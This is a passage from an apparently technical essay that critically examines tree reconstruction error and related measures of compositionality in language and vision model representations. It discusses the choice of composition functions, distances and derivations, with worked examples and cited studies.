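| GPT-2, average | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

(The ratios that the paper prints for GPT-2's last token repeat those for BERT's start marker digit for digit, presumably by mistake.)

Most of the ratios are well below 1, so the parts carry information about the whole. But in most rows, copying the right part does nearly as well as the affine function, although copying uses only one part. Copying works when a phrase resembles its right part, and in English the right part is often most of the phrase, as in "he" plus "said simultaneously, 'I wish they were emeralds'". The evidence that these models combine both parts is therefore the difference between the affine and right-copy columns, which is largest for GPT-2's averages and almost zero for the start markers of BERT and RoBERTa.

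For DeBERTa's start marker, the affine function had a raw similarity of 0.9997, the highest in its row, and a ratio of 0.94. A function that predicted a point near the middle of the cone for every phrase would produce both numbers. Copying the left part gives a much better ratio but a larger raw error. The ratio is therefore useful for checking whether a prediction depends on the phrase, but not for ranking composition functions by accuracy.

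### Does averaging make a representation additive?

For averaged representations there is a reason to expect a low error before any model has learned anything about meaning. Suppose that every token had a fixed vector, whatever its neighbours. The average for a phrase with m tokens in its left part and n in its right part would then be

(m × left average + n × right average) / (m + n),

which is a weighted sum of the two part vectors. If both parts always had the same length, addition would give zero error under cosine distance. The sum would rebuild "lip service" just as well as "application form".

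Real language models adjust each token's vector to its context, and the lengths of the parts vary, so the formula holds only roughly. Averaging may account for much of the low error in the lower half of the table, but this is an inference, not a finding of Liu and Neubig. Consistent with this, the ratios for copying the right part are lower with averages than with start markers for BERT and RoBERTa, as expected if the longer part dominates the average. In the treebank data, longer phrases also had higher similarity scores under averaging, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and score, compared with −0.07 to 0.17 for start markers. Adding a word changes the context of a long phrase less than that of a short one, so the tokens of a long phrase behave more like fixed vectors.

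Crowding could also explain the effect of length, because averages over many tokens tend to resemble each other. The contrast is much weaker on a smaller set of phrases that Liu and Neubig collected for human rating, where DeBERTa's scores correlate with length at 0.41 for the start marker and 0.45 for the average. Running the same fit on averages of fixed word vectors would show how much of the result comes from averaging.

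### Wavelet components in a vision transformer

Images have no ready-made parts like the words that recur across phrases. *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore obtains parts with the discrete wavelet transform, which splits an image into a blurred version and three images of fine detail, one each for horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure. Adding these four images pixel by pixel recovers the original exactly.

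Each picture has four components that occur in no other picture. Free fitting would be pointless here because it could give each image its own part vectors and reach an error of zero. Purushottamdas and colleagues therefore ran each component separately through a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They then combined the four resulting vectors and passed the combination to the network's own classifier.

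The smaller of their two networks classified 79.2 percent of the original images correctly, but only 13 percent from the sum with equal weights. With one learned weight per component, accuracy rose to 77.5 percent. When they split the blurred image once more, making seven components, accuracy was 0.5 percent with equal weights and 51 percent with learned weights, compared with 83 percent for the original images.

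Equal weights may do so badly because they overcount a constant part of the network's output. If a network multiplied its input by a matrix A and added a constant b, the sum of the four component vectors would contain b four times, while the vector of the original image would contain it only once. Real vision transformers are far more complex, but they also produce a sizeable vector for a nearly blank image, and a detail image is mostly blank. The constant in Liu and Neubig's affine function can correct for such a surplus, but the combinations in the wavelet study have no constant.

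Much of the 77.5 percent may come from the blurred image, which resembles the whole photograph much as the right-hand part of a phrase resembles the whole phrase. In one fit, the learned weights were 2.02 for the blurred image and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the three kinds of detail, and the blurred image dominated in the other fits as well. A classifier still classifies a slightly blurred photograph of a dog as a dog. Purushottamdas and colleagues report no accuracy for the blurred image alone, so it is unclear how much the other three components contribute.

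The number is also not a reconstruction error in Andreas's sense. Purushottamdas and colleagues considered distances between such long vectors unreliable, so they chose the weights to make the classifier's output for the combination match its output for the original. Two vectors can get the same label and still lie far apart. Even the labels agreed less often than the similar accuracies suggest. With learned weights and four components, the smaller network gave the combination the same label as the original image in about 87 percent of cases.

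### When the error and human ratings disagree

Liu and Neubig expected phrases with high similarity scores to be those people call compositional. To control for frequency, they matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and nearly the same frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional).

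The rank correlations between these ratings and the models' scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. The scores are similarities, not errors, so a positive correlation now means agreement, and 0.19 is the figure to compare with Andreas's −0.34. RoBERTa's two representations and BERT's average had correlations between 0.13 and 0.19, and the other five were within 0.05 of zero. In pairs where people rated the idiom as less compositional than its match, the best representation identified the idiom 60 percent of the time.

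A second test needs no composition function. The raters also judged how much each part contributes to the meaning of a phrase, and Liu and Neubig checked whether the phrase's vector lay closer to that of the more important part. The models' accuracy ranged from 43.9 to 52.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. RoBERTa, for example, placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas". (The formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, probably a slip in the notation. Taken literally, it would turn the range into 47 to 56 percent, which is still close to guessing.)

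Liu and Neubig conclude that language models may not properly distinguish compositional phrases from idioms. Later evidence partly supports this. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) took the embeddings of the parts from each model and tested 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", for which people had rated how well the parts predict the meaning. The resulting scores correlated with these ratings at −0.11 for BERT, but at 0.22 to 0.28 for newer models from Mistral, OpenAI and Google built to turn texts into vectors. The ratings and procedure were the same for all four models, so the difference must come from the models or from how the researchers extracted their vectors.

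Still, 0.28 is low, and better models may not raise it much. Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", that have no established meaning. For Mistral's model, the average similarity between the sum of the two word vectors and the compound's vector was 0.862 for invented compounds and 0.854 for real ones. If the special meanings of real compounds strongly affected their vectors, the real ones should have been clearly harder to predict.

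Vectors could contain such meanings without the error showing it. If an idiom shifts a phrase's vector sideways by a tenth of its length, the cosine distance changes by only about 0.005, which ordinary differences in topic or length can hide. A trained classifier can find a small but consistent shift that an overall distance misses. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and two other model families to predict whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. It does with "new record" but not with "alleged thief", since an alleged thief may not be a thief. The classifiers did better than chance across models and layers. Liu and Neubig tested different models, but this result is a reason not to conclude from a low correlation that a model's vectors fail to capture idiomatic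 meanings.

Comparing errors with ratings also has problems. Liu and Neubig told their raters to consider a phrase's idiomatic meaning and to look it up if necessary, while the models received the phrase without a surrounding sentence. Length affected most models' scores but not the ratings. Ratings also measure something different from item-level errors. As *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) puts it, "compositionality is a property of a language, not of a phrase". A rating is about what a phrase means in English, while an item-level error is about where one phrase lies relative to a pattern fitted to many others.

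Disagreement with the ratings still counts against the measure, because Andreas presented the correlation of −0.34 as a way of validating his approach, and agreement can't count in its favour unless disagreement counts against it. But it counts only against using item-level errors to detect idioms, for which the evidence is weak under both procedures. The error can still be used to describe how a model arranges its vectors. If a model places "lip service" exactly at the sum of its vectors for "lip" and "service", its representation of that phrase is additive, and the zero error is correct even though English speakers would call the phrase an idiom.

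## Choosing the composition function

Free part vectors already make a low error easier to reach, and an evaluator can also fit the composition function. Andreas allows this when nobody knows the right function in advance. But unless the evaluator limits the function, the fit can be vacuous.

### A lookup table fits any code

In Remark 2, Andreas proves that some composition function always gives zero error if every input has its own derivation. His function is a table. Take the holistic code. Give blue, red, circle and square four different embeddings, no matter which, and define the star by

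blue * circle = hj, blue * square = ia, red * circle = bf, red * square = db,

where each word stands for its embedding. For all other pairs of vectors the star can return anything. Every reconstruction now equals the real message, so the error is zero, but the function only repeats the data. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the table would have 625 rows.

The condition about derivations is necessary, because one row of the table cannot return two different vectors for two pictures of a blue circle.

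The Remark also omits a condition. Andreas fills the table with the model's own representations, so that f(a) * f(b) = f(x). This fails if two parts share a representation but their wholes do not. For example, the text network in the previous section places "red" and "blue" at the same point. If the single words are inputs too, no composition function gives zero error on that network. The problem does not arise when the data contain only whole objects, because the evaluator can then give every primitive a different embedding.

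### The dispute over vacuity in semantics

Semanticists argued about the same problem in the 1990s. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that for any assignment m of meanings to expressions there is another assignment μ with

μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where st is the expression formed by joining s and t. The new meaning of every expression is a function. Applying the meaning of s to the meaning of t gives the meaning of the whole, and applying it to the expression s itself recovers the old meaning. In his example, the new meaning of "high" is a table with one entry that leads from "wall" to the meaning of "high wall" and another that leads from "seas" to the open sea. The idiom "high seas" then satisfies the principle just as well as "high wall" does, since a function that someone defines case by case is still a function.

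Zadrozny concluded that the principle needs a restriction on the class of functions, and illustrated this with numerals. If we split off the last digit, 325 becomes 32 and 5, its value is 10 × 32 + 5, and the rule 10x + y works for every numeral. If we split off the first digit instead, 325 is 100 × 3 + 25 but 35 is 10 × 3 + 5, so the multiplier varies. He proved that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right result for all numerals. His grammar also allows a part to start with zeros, and in that case no function works, because 05 and 5 have the same value and a function given 3 and 5 would have to return both 305 and 35.

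The argument about 05 and 5 applies a general test from Westerståhl's (1998) reply, *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*. Meanings are compositional exactly when replacing a part with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. In an example he borrows from two other semanticists, "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but "He whistles" makes sense only after the first. A theory that equates meaning with truth conditions therefore fails the test.

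Zadrozny's construction avoids such failures by changing the meanings. The two sentences about the park get different tables, so they are no longer synonyms. A language in which no two expressions have the same meaning can never fail the test. Westerståhl points out a much easier way to arrange this, which is to pair each expression with its old meaning and use the pair as its new meaning. The result is compositional, but nobody learns anything about the language from it.

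The philosophers Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier made a similar complaint. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, report it as two objections: the new functions are not the meanings that the theory started with, and one could just as well let every expression mean itself. They answer that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague. They also prove a version of the theorem in which expressions that can replace each other everywhere get the same new meaning. When two expressions cannot replace each other everywhere, any compositional theory has to give them different meanings, so in their view the critics are demanding something that the principle does not require.

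I think the two sides disagree mainly about what the theorist may change.

Compositionality is a real constraint when the meanings of both parts and wholes are fixed, and the numerals do not satisfy it, but it rules out nothing when the meanings of the parts can be chosen freely.

Tree reconstruction error takes the representations of the wholes from the network, so these are fixed. If an evaluator also fits the part vectors freely, Zadrozny's result applies, because every primitive can have its own vector. If the part vectors come from the model, Westerståhl's test applies, but two vectors with many decimals are almost never exactly equal, so an unrestricted composition function could treat a difference in the sixth decimal as the difference between red and blue.

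One way to prevent this is to limit how much the function's output can change when an input changes. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) includes such a limit, a number c, in its measure of a model's complexity. Changing one input by some amount changes the output by at most c times as much, and a model with a larger c counts as more complex. This limit works when the part vectors come from the model, but it is not enough when the evaluator fits the vectors freely and inputs have two parts, because the evaluator can move the vectors further apart until even a lookup table has a small c.

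### Addition and linear composition

For coloured shapes, linear composition, θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′, can't achieve a lower error than addition, even though the evaluator fits two matrices as well as the embeddings. The colour always comes first, so A multiplies every colour vector and B multiplies every shape vector. If we replace each colour vector θ with Aθ and each shape vector θ′ with Bθ′, addition gives exactly the same reconstructions. Linear composition can also match addition, by setting A and B to the identity matrix, so the lowest possible errors are equal for any network and distance function. Korbak and colleagues tried both functions and found that they performed similarly.

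The matrices matter when the same primitive can occur on either side. Under addition, "boat house" and "house boat" have the same reconstruction. Linear composition in effect gives each word two vectors, Aθ for the first position and Bθ for the second. If there are no more words than dimensions, A and B can be chosen to produce any two sets of vectors. Linear composition is then equivalent to addition that treats "house in first position" and "house in second position" as separate primitives. With more words than dimensions, the two sets of vectors constrain each other.

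Nesting also makes a difference. The linear reconstruction of ⟨big, ⟨blue, circle⟩⟩ is

A(big) + B(A(blue) + B(circle)),

so B acts on the whole inner phrase. Suppose a network represents each phrase by a single number, and changing a circle into a square adds 4 in "blue circle" but only 2 in "big blue circle". Addition requires the same change in both phrases. Linear composition can fit both if B halves whatever it multiplies.

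### Regular codes that addition misses

Addition can fail completely on codes that follow a simple rule. Suppose a network receives the positions of two light switches, one upstairs and one downstairs, and computes their exclusive-or, returning 1 if exactly one switch is on. For off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on, it returns 0, 1, 1 and 0. By the rule for two-by-two codes, the lowest average error under addition is a quarter of the size of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0, or 0.5. Predicting 0 for every input gives the same error. Linear composition cannot reduce it, because the upstairs switch always comes first.

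If off is 0 and on is 1, the formula x + y − 2xy reproduces the code exactly. Like addition, it is a formula, not a lookup table. The table below compares it with addition and multiplication on three codes, where the numbers for the switch positions can be chosen freely.

| Code for off-off, off-on, on-off, on-on | x + y | xy | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 (number of switches on) | zero error | some error | some error |
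| 0, 0, 0, 1 (both on) | some error | zero error | some error |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 (exactly one on) | some error | some error | zero error |

Each function fits only one of the three codes. A high error therefore shows only that the code lacks the kind of regularity the evaluator chose to look for. A neural network used as the composition function can fit all three codes, but with enough hidden units it can also fit any other finite code.

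### Korbak and colleagues' nine codes

Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on their artificial codes. Each code has messages for 25 colours combined with 25 shapes, except the negation code, which has only two shapes. Several codes treat colours and shapes as numbers. The examples below come from the smaller samples printed in their paper, and the letters mean different things in each code.

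| Code | Blue circle | How the message arises |
|---|---|---|
| One letter per part | hi | h for blue, i for circle |
| Order-sensitive | da | the same letters serve for colours and shapes |
| Negation | a!x | a for blue, "not x" for circle |
| Context-sensitive | e, h or eh | colour, shape or both, depending on what the listener needs |
| Rotated | ef | one letter for colour minus shape, one for colour plus shape |
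| Entangled | jd | as in the rotated code, but with remainders after division |
| Diagonal | jj | one letter for colour plus shape, one for the place along that diagonal |
| Holistic | hj | a random pair of letters that no other object has |
| Random | eg | two random letters, which another object may share |

They regard the first code as trivially compositional, the next six as non-trivially compositional and the last two as not compositional. They scored the codes with tree reconstruction error and six other measures. Topographic similarity measures whether objects with more parts in common have more similar messages. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in the message carries information about only one part, and bag-of-words disentanglement measures whether the number of times each letter occurs does. Context independence measures whether letters and parts have a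 stable pairing, and conflict count is the number of violations of that pairing. To measure generalisation, they trained a neural listener on 80 percent of the objects and tested it on the rest.

Almost all the measures gave the first code a high score and the holistic and random codes low ones. They differed on the six codes in between. Topographic similarity, both kinds of disentanglement, context independence and conflict count gave high scores only to the simplest of these, such as the negation and order-sensitive codes. (Conflict count is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes, because it requires as many letters as parts.) The listener generalised poorly on five of the six, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. Only tree reconstruction error, with linear composition, gave all six a high score.

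They then replaced linear composition with a neural network that had 50 hidden units. The error became low even for the random and holistic codes, which is an example of the vacuous fit described in Remark 2. The context-sensitive code, which is regular, now scored badly, presumably because gradient descent got stuck. A more flexible function therefore does not guarantee a lower measured error.

### The part played by the distance

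Linear composition fits the rotated code, even though it is equivalent to addition for two-part inputs and addition fails on exclusive-or. It fits because Korbak and colleagues use cross-entropy as the distance, so the scores for the letters do not have to match particular numbers, as long as the right letter has the highest score.

Number the colours and shapes from 0 to 24, and let the first letter stand for the difference c − s between colour c and shape s. Give the letter for difference k the score

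−k² + 2k(c − s).

This score equals (c − s)² − (k − (c − s))², so it is highest when k = c − s, and every other letter scores at least 1 less. Addition can produce the score because it is the sum of a colour part, 2kc − k², and a shape part, −2ks. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings the probability of the right letter as close to 1 as we like. Korbak and colleagues' penalty on large values limits this scaling, but the error is small.

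Under Andreas's distance for messages, the reconstruction has to match a grid of ones and zeros. For two neighbouring colours and the two shapes with the same numbers, the entries for "difference 0" are 1, 0, 0, 1. This is the exclusive-or pattern with ones and zeros exchanged, so addition cannot fit it. The rotated code is therefore perfectly regular under one distance and irregular under the other, even though the derivations and composition function are the same.

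Additive scores can fit the other non-trivial codes too. The sum of colour and shape can be fitted in the same way as the difference. The second letter of the diagonal code stands for the smaller of s and 24 − c. Additive scores pick it out if each letter k starts with a score of k, loses 100 if k is greater than s, and loses another 100 if k is greater than 24 − c. In the context-sensitive code, the embedding of the context can add 100 to all the colour letters or to all the shape letters, provided these are different letters, as in the printed sample. In the negation code, !x is in effect a two-letter spelling of "circle". The derivation ⟨blue, circle⟩ does not contain "not", so a low error for this code is no evidence that the measure can detect negation.

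Addition fails if the differences wrap round like hours on a clock. Suppose that colours and shapes are numbered from 0 to n − 1 and that the letter stands for c − s modulo n, the remainder after division by n. Each pair's margin is the score of the right letter minus the score of the next letter round the clock. If addition always picked the right letter, every margin would be positive, and so would their sum over all n² pairs. But for any fixed colour, as the shape runs through all its values, the right letter runs through all n letters once, and so does the next letter. The colour's embedding therefore contributes the same total to both sets of scores and cancels out. The same holds for each shape, so the margins add up to zero and no additive scores can pick the right letter for every pair.

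A similar calculation shows that the average cross-entropy for such a code cannot fall below log n, the value for giving all letters equal scores, so addition does no better than guessing. For n = 2, the code is exclusive-or.

Korbak and colleagues' formula for the entangled code takes remainders after division by 10, so the code should be clock-like. In the printed sample of five colours and five shapes, however, the differences run from −4 to 4 and never wrap round. The entangled sample is the rotated sample with different letters. Remainders modulo 10 would allow at most 100 different messages for the 625 objects, so the full code must have used a divisor other than 10 if each object had its own message. The high score for the entangled code is therefore not evidence that tree reconstruction error can detect clock-like codes.

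The proof also shows why counting parameters is a poor way to judge whether a fit is vacuous. The rotated code needs at least 49 letters, so each primitive embedding has at least 98 numbers. The 50 embeddings together have at least 4,900, far more than the 1,250 letters in the messages. Addition still fails on random codes because it cannot produce certain patterns, however large the embeddings are. For example, if the four combinations of two colours and two shapes have the letters p, q, q, p in some position, no additive scores can give all four the right letter.

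### Fixing a simple function in advance

Andreas considers some prior commitment to a restricted function "essentially inevitable". The restriction has to be tight. Zadrozny notes that polynomials of unlimited degree can match any finite set of values, so requiring a polynomial is not enough. If he allows only polynomials of degree 1, three values are enough to fix the rule for numerals like 32 followed by 5, and to show that 3 followed by 25 has no such rule. A neural network that the evaluator can enlarge at will resembles the polynomials of unlimited degree.

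It is sensible to start with addition and use a more expressive function only when the derivations give a reason to, such as matrices when the same part can occur in two positions. The evaluator can then report the error for each function and run the same functions on a random code, as Korbak and colleagues did. However, this approach counts regularities outside the chosen family of functions, such as exclusive-or, as errors.

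### Limiting what passes up the tree

Another remedy keeps a flexible network but restricts the information that each part can contribute. Verna Dankers and Ivan Titov did this in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* with a Tree-LSTM, a network that works upwards through a derivation and computes a vector for each branching point from the vectors of its two parts. Such a network can follow the tree without composing anything until the top, because a large enough vector can store all the words below it.

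They demonstrated this with sums such as (10 − (5 + 3)). In 12 percent of the 14,903 training expressions, they made 0 in the right half of the tree take the value of the leftmost number in the whole expression. To handle these exceptions, the network has to carry the position of every 0 up the tree, whereas an ordinary sum only needs the running result. The unrestricted network came close to the right answers even for the exceptions.

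Dankers and Titov then added a bottleneck in three ways: penalising the information that passes upwards, randomly deleting numbers in the vectors during training, and shortening the vectors. Each bottleneck harmed the exceptions much more than the ordinary sums. The distance between an expression's vectors in the restricted and unrestricted networks can therefore serve as a measure of error for that expression, and ranking the expressions by this distance put the exceptions towards the end.

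On sentences from film reviews, the same method ranked sarcasm and reversals of sentiment as less compositional than sentences whose parts were all positive or all negative. This is weaker evidence than the sums provide, because nobody knows the right ranking for the reviews, and Dankers and Titov appear to have chosen the strength of the bottleneck by comparing the resulting rankings with those of a network that received only the sentiment of each word. They also retrained other models on part of the data and tested them on either the most or the least compositional sentences. An LSTM, an older type of language network, correctly classified 50.5 percent of the most compositional sentences and 39.4 percent of the least. RoBERTa scored 54.6 and 51.6 percent on the same two groups, but 56.5 percent on a random selection.

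A bottleneck does not prevent the network from learning a lookup table for coloured shapes. To rebuild either the one-letter-per-part code or the holistic code, the network needs the same information, namely which of 25 colours and which of 25 shapes an object has. The codes differ in the function that combines colour and shape, and the bottleneck limits what passes into that function, not the function itself. The method does detect exceptions that depend on details a regular rule could discard.

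### Charging for the length of the function

The remaining remedy allows any function but penalizes it for the length of its description. Zadrozny proposed this in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* as a repair for his own theorem. He argued that of all the ways to make a set of meanings compositional, only the shortest should count. His example combines 10 verbs with 100 nouns, all regular except "kick bucket", which means to die. Listing the 1,000 phrases with their meanings takes 18,000 symbols. Grouping the verbs and nouns into classes reduces this to fewer than 300, including a separate line of 18 symbols for the idiom. A language made up entirely of idioms would still need the full list.

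Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turned the same idea into a score for representations. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. When the evaluator supplies a description of each input, such as "blue circle", the score is

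C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / (K(g) + K(Z|W, g)),

where Z contains all the representations, W contains the descriptions, and g is the function that leads from descriptions to representations. (The paper writes f for this function.) K(g) is the length of the function's program, and K(Z|W, g) is the length of the corrections for whatever the function gets wrong. Tree reconstruction error measures only something like the corrections. A more general version of the score has no supplied descriptions and searches for the parts that make the whole program shortest.

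A lookup table eliminates the corrections but makes K(g) enormous. In Elmoznino and colleagues' example, sentences have M words from a vocabulary of size V, and each sentence has an arbitrary representation, so the table needs V^M entries. If the representation instead joins one fixed vector per word, V vectors and a few lines of code are enough. For four-word sentences and a 25-word vocabulary, the table needs 390,625 entries, while the second method needs 25 vectors.

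The numerator prevents a collapsed network, which gives every input the same vector, from scoring well, because its K(Z) is tiny. It also makes the score depend on the amount of data. Suppose we draw 10,000 objects at random from 25 colours and 25 shapes. Each vector takes 100 bits to write down, and there is no noise. Specifying the objects takes about 93,000 bits. An additive code needs 50 vectors, or 5,000 bits, so its score is 98,000 / 5,000, or 19.6 (ignoring the few bits for the addition). An arbitrary code needs 625 vectors, or 62,500 bits, and scores 2.5. But with 100,000 objects, the arbitrary code scores 15.9, almost as much as the additive code on the smaller sample. Scores are therefore comparable only between datasets of the same size.

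No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated the general version of the score only for artificial representations whose generating program they knew. When the descriptions were supplied, they used prequential coding. In this method, a neural network trains on the first items and predicts the next one. The less probable the network considered that item, the more bits are needed to encode it. The network then trains on that item too, and the process repeats. The total number of bits over all items is the estimate of K(Z|W). If the rule is simple, the network soon learns it, and the later items need few bits.

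In one experiment, artificial agents developed a code for describing objects, and the score was computed with the messages as W and the objects as Z. After ordinary training the score was 1, the lowest possible, which means the messages did not help compress the objects. The score was higher when the agents were periodically reset and had to learn the code from the previous generation. In another experiment, five natural languages received nearly equal scores. This was likely from the start, because four of the five sets of sentences were machine translations of the same English captions, and the representations came from a multilingual model built to give translations similar vectors.

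The estimate also depends on the network that makes the predictions, so the evaluator's choice of network again determines which functions count as simple. A clock-like code has a very short program, "subtract and take the remainder", so its true score is high. But a network that has to learn remainders from examples may need so many that the prequential code length is almost as great as for a random code.

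## Choosing the derivations of the inputs

Addition cannot fit the exclusive-or code for two light switches if the parts are the switches' positions, but it can fit the code perfectly if the evaluator describes the same inputs using different parts.

In the table, the bits a and b are the positions of the upstairs and downstairs switches, with 0 for off and 1 for on.

| a | b | Third bit: do a and b differ? | Representation |
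|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

With a and b as the parts, the lowest average error is 0.5. The evaluator could instead use a and the third bit, which also identify every item because together they determine b. If "yes" has the value 1 and every other part has the value 0, the sums match all four representations and the error is zero. The network, the composition function and the distance are the same in both cases.

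The new description is not easier to fit in general. For example, if a network represents each item by b, the error is zero when the parts are a and b, but 0.5 when they are a and the third bit.

There are three ways to pick two of these bits as the parts. If we write each bit as −1 or 1, any four numbers are the sum of a constant and multiples of a, b and the third bit. An additive fit that uses two of the bits has an average error equal to the size of the multiple of the bit it leaves out. An evaluator who tries all three descriptions and reports the lowest error can therefore make four arbitrary numbers look more additive than they are. An evaluator who is free to invent any parts can fit even the holistic code without error, for the same reason that such a code can count as intersective. Choosing the derivations before looking at the representations is therefore safer. Anyone who compares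 several descriptions should also allow the shuffled control derivations the same number of tries.

The choice of parts matters in current language models too. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vector into a sum of learned features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed various subsets of them and let the model continue from the altered vector. They checked how well the sum of the features' separate effects predicted a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. For comparison, they split the same total into 16 other vectors using random rotations. The learned features were more additive in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, addition left about 2 percent of the variation unexplained with the learned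 features and 12 percent with the rotated vectors. This score concerns behaviour, and its parts are pieces of an internal vector instead of attributes of the input. But both splits used the same model and total vector, so the difference comes from the choice of parts.

### What can justify a description

Statistics alone do not favour either description of the switches. If a and b come from independent tosses of a fair coin, then a and the third bit are also independent and evenly distributed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for continuous factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a paper on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations that keep a dataset's factors apart. They showed that for any set of two or more independent factors, another set could have produced exactly the same data.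 *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a change in one of the original factors changes all of the new ones, so a network that separates the first set must mix up the second. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a method needs assumptions about both the models and the data to find the true factors.

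Such assumptions can come from the process that generated the data. *KamonBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses computer-generated pictures of Japanese family crests. The generator builds each crest from a container, a modifier and a motif, so the evaluator knows all three for every picture. For the switches, the process is a reason to choose a and b as the parts, because a person can flip one switch without touching the other. To change a while keeping the third bit fixed, they would have to flip both. This argument depends on knowing what can change separately, since a program could produce the same data by drawing a and the third bit at random and calculating b from them. Photographs and ordinary sentences do not come with a generator that shows which parts to choose.

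The task can favour a different description. In an example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the colour of a handwritten digit is noise, like the stroke and the angle, when a network only has to identify the digit, but becomes a relevant factor when it has to pick out blue even numbers. Similarly, if the two switches control one lamp that is on when their positions differ, a network trained to predict the lamp needs only the third bit. But justifying a description by the task can be circular. Here the third bit is the same as the network's output, so zero error shows only that the network has learned its task.

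A fair comparison has to count the complexity of both the composition function and the derivation. Choosing a and the third bit simplifies the composition function, because addition is a simpler rule than x + y − 2xy. But if the evaluator starts from the switch positions, calculating the third bit requires an exclusive-or, so that operation has only moved from the composition function to the derivation.

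### Missing factors, wrong groupings and correlated parts

A derivation can omit a factor that affects the representations. In the worked example with a red circle at (0, 0), a red square at (0, 2), a blue circle at (2, 0) and a blue square at (2, 6), the average error of 1 looked like an interaction between colour and shape. Suppose the blue square was the only large object, and the network adds (0, 4) to the representation of anything large. Then the network is additive, and the whole error comes from omitting size from the derivations.

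Adding size to these four derivations would reduce the error to zero for any network, because the vector for "large" would occur only once and could be chosen to cancel any misfit. The evaluator therefore needs more large objects to test whether size is the explanation. If it is, a large red circle should lie at (0, 4). If all the blue objects had been large, the vector for blue would have included the effect of size, and the error would not have shown that size was missing from the derivations.

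An evaluator can try to remove the unlisted factors from the representations instead of listing every factor. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) did this for three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They trained linear classifiers to recognise each listed factor and kept only the directions that the classifiers used. After rescaling so that a few directions could not dominate, they measured how much of the remaining variation a sum of part vectors explained. The share was 0.4 to 0.6 on three image datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

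This procedure can also remove interactions between the listed factors. Suppose a network represents the switches by three numbers, a, b and the third bit, each written as −1 or 1. Classifiers for a and b use only the first two numbers, so the procedure drops the third and what remains is additive, even though a third of the variation in the full vectors is interaction. The score of Uselis and colleagues therefore describes only the part of the representation from which a linear classifier can read the listed factors.

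A derivation may also list the right parts but group them wrongly. An additive fit cannot detect this, because the sum is the same for every grouping, but other composition functions can. Suppose the function averages two parts, and a network places "dog" at 0, "food" at 4 and "bowl" at 8. The derivation ⟨⟨dog, food⟩, bowl⟩, for a bowl that holds dog food, gives a reconstruction of 5, so the error is zero if the network places the phrase at 5. The derivation ⟨dog, ⟨food, bowl⟩⟩ would instead give a reconstruction of 3 and an error of 2, provided that other inputs fix the three word vectors. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Andreas's method. An evaluator who takes the trees from one theory of syntax may fail to recognise that a network is compositional under another.

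Correlations between the parts weaken the test, because additivity can be tested only on combinations whose representations can be predicted from the other combinations. Suppose a dataset with 25 colours and 25 shapes contains every shape in blue and every colour as a circle, and no other combinations. Addition fits these 49 combinations exactly, whatever their representations are, because the blue objects determine the shape vectors, the circles determine the colour vectors, and no objects remain to test whether those vectors predict new combinations.

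With less extreme correlations, the average error can still be small even when the interaction is large. In the four-object example with the blue square at (2, 6), the average error is 1. If the dataset instead contained 1,000 copies each of the red circle and the blue square, but only one blue circle and one red square, the best fit would put the entire misfit of 4 on the two rare objects, and the average error would drop to about 0.002. Giving each combination the same weight prevents this.

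### Several inputs with one derivation

Two photographs with the derivation "red circle" have the same reconstruction, so if their representations differ, the reconstruction cannot match both. If a network represents one photograph as the number 0 and the other as 2, the distances from any reconstruction to these two numbers add up to at least 2. The average error over the two photographs is then at least 1, whatever the composition function.

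The evaluator can find this floor for a whole dataset by fitting a separate vector to each derivation, without any composition. Suppose the tree reconstruction error is 1.1. If the floor is 1, composing the vectors from parts adds 0.1 to the error, but if the floor is 0.2, it adds 0.9.

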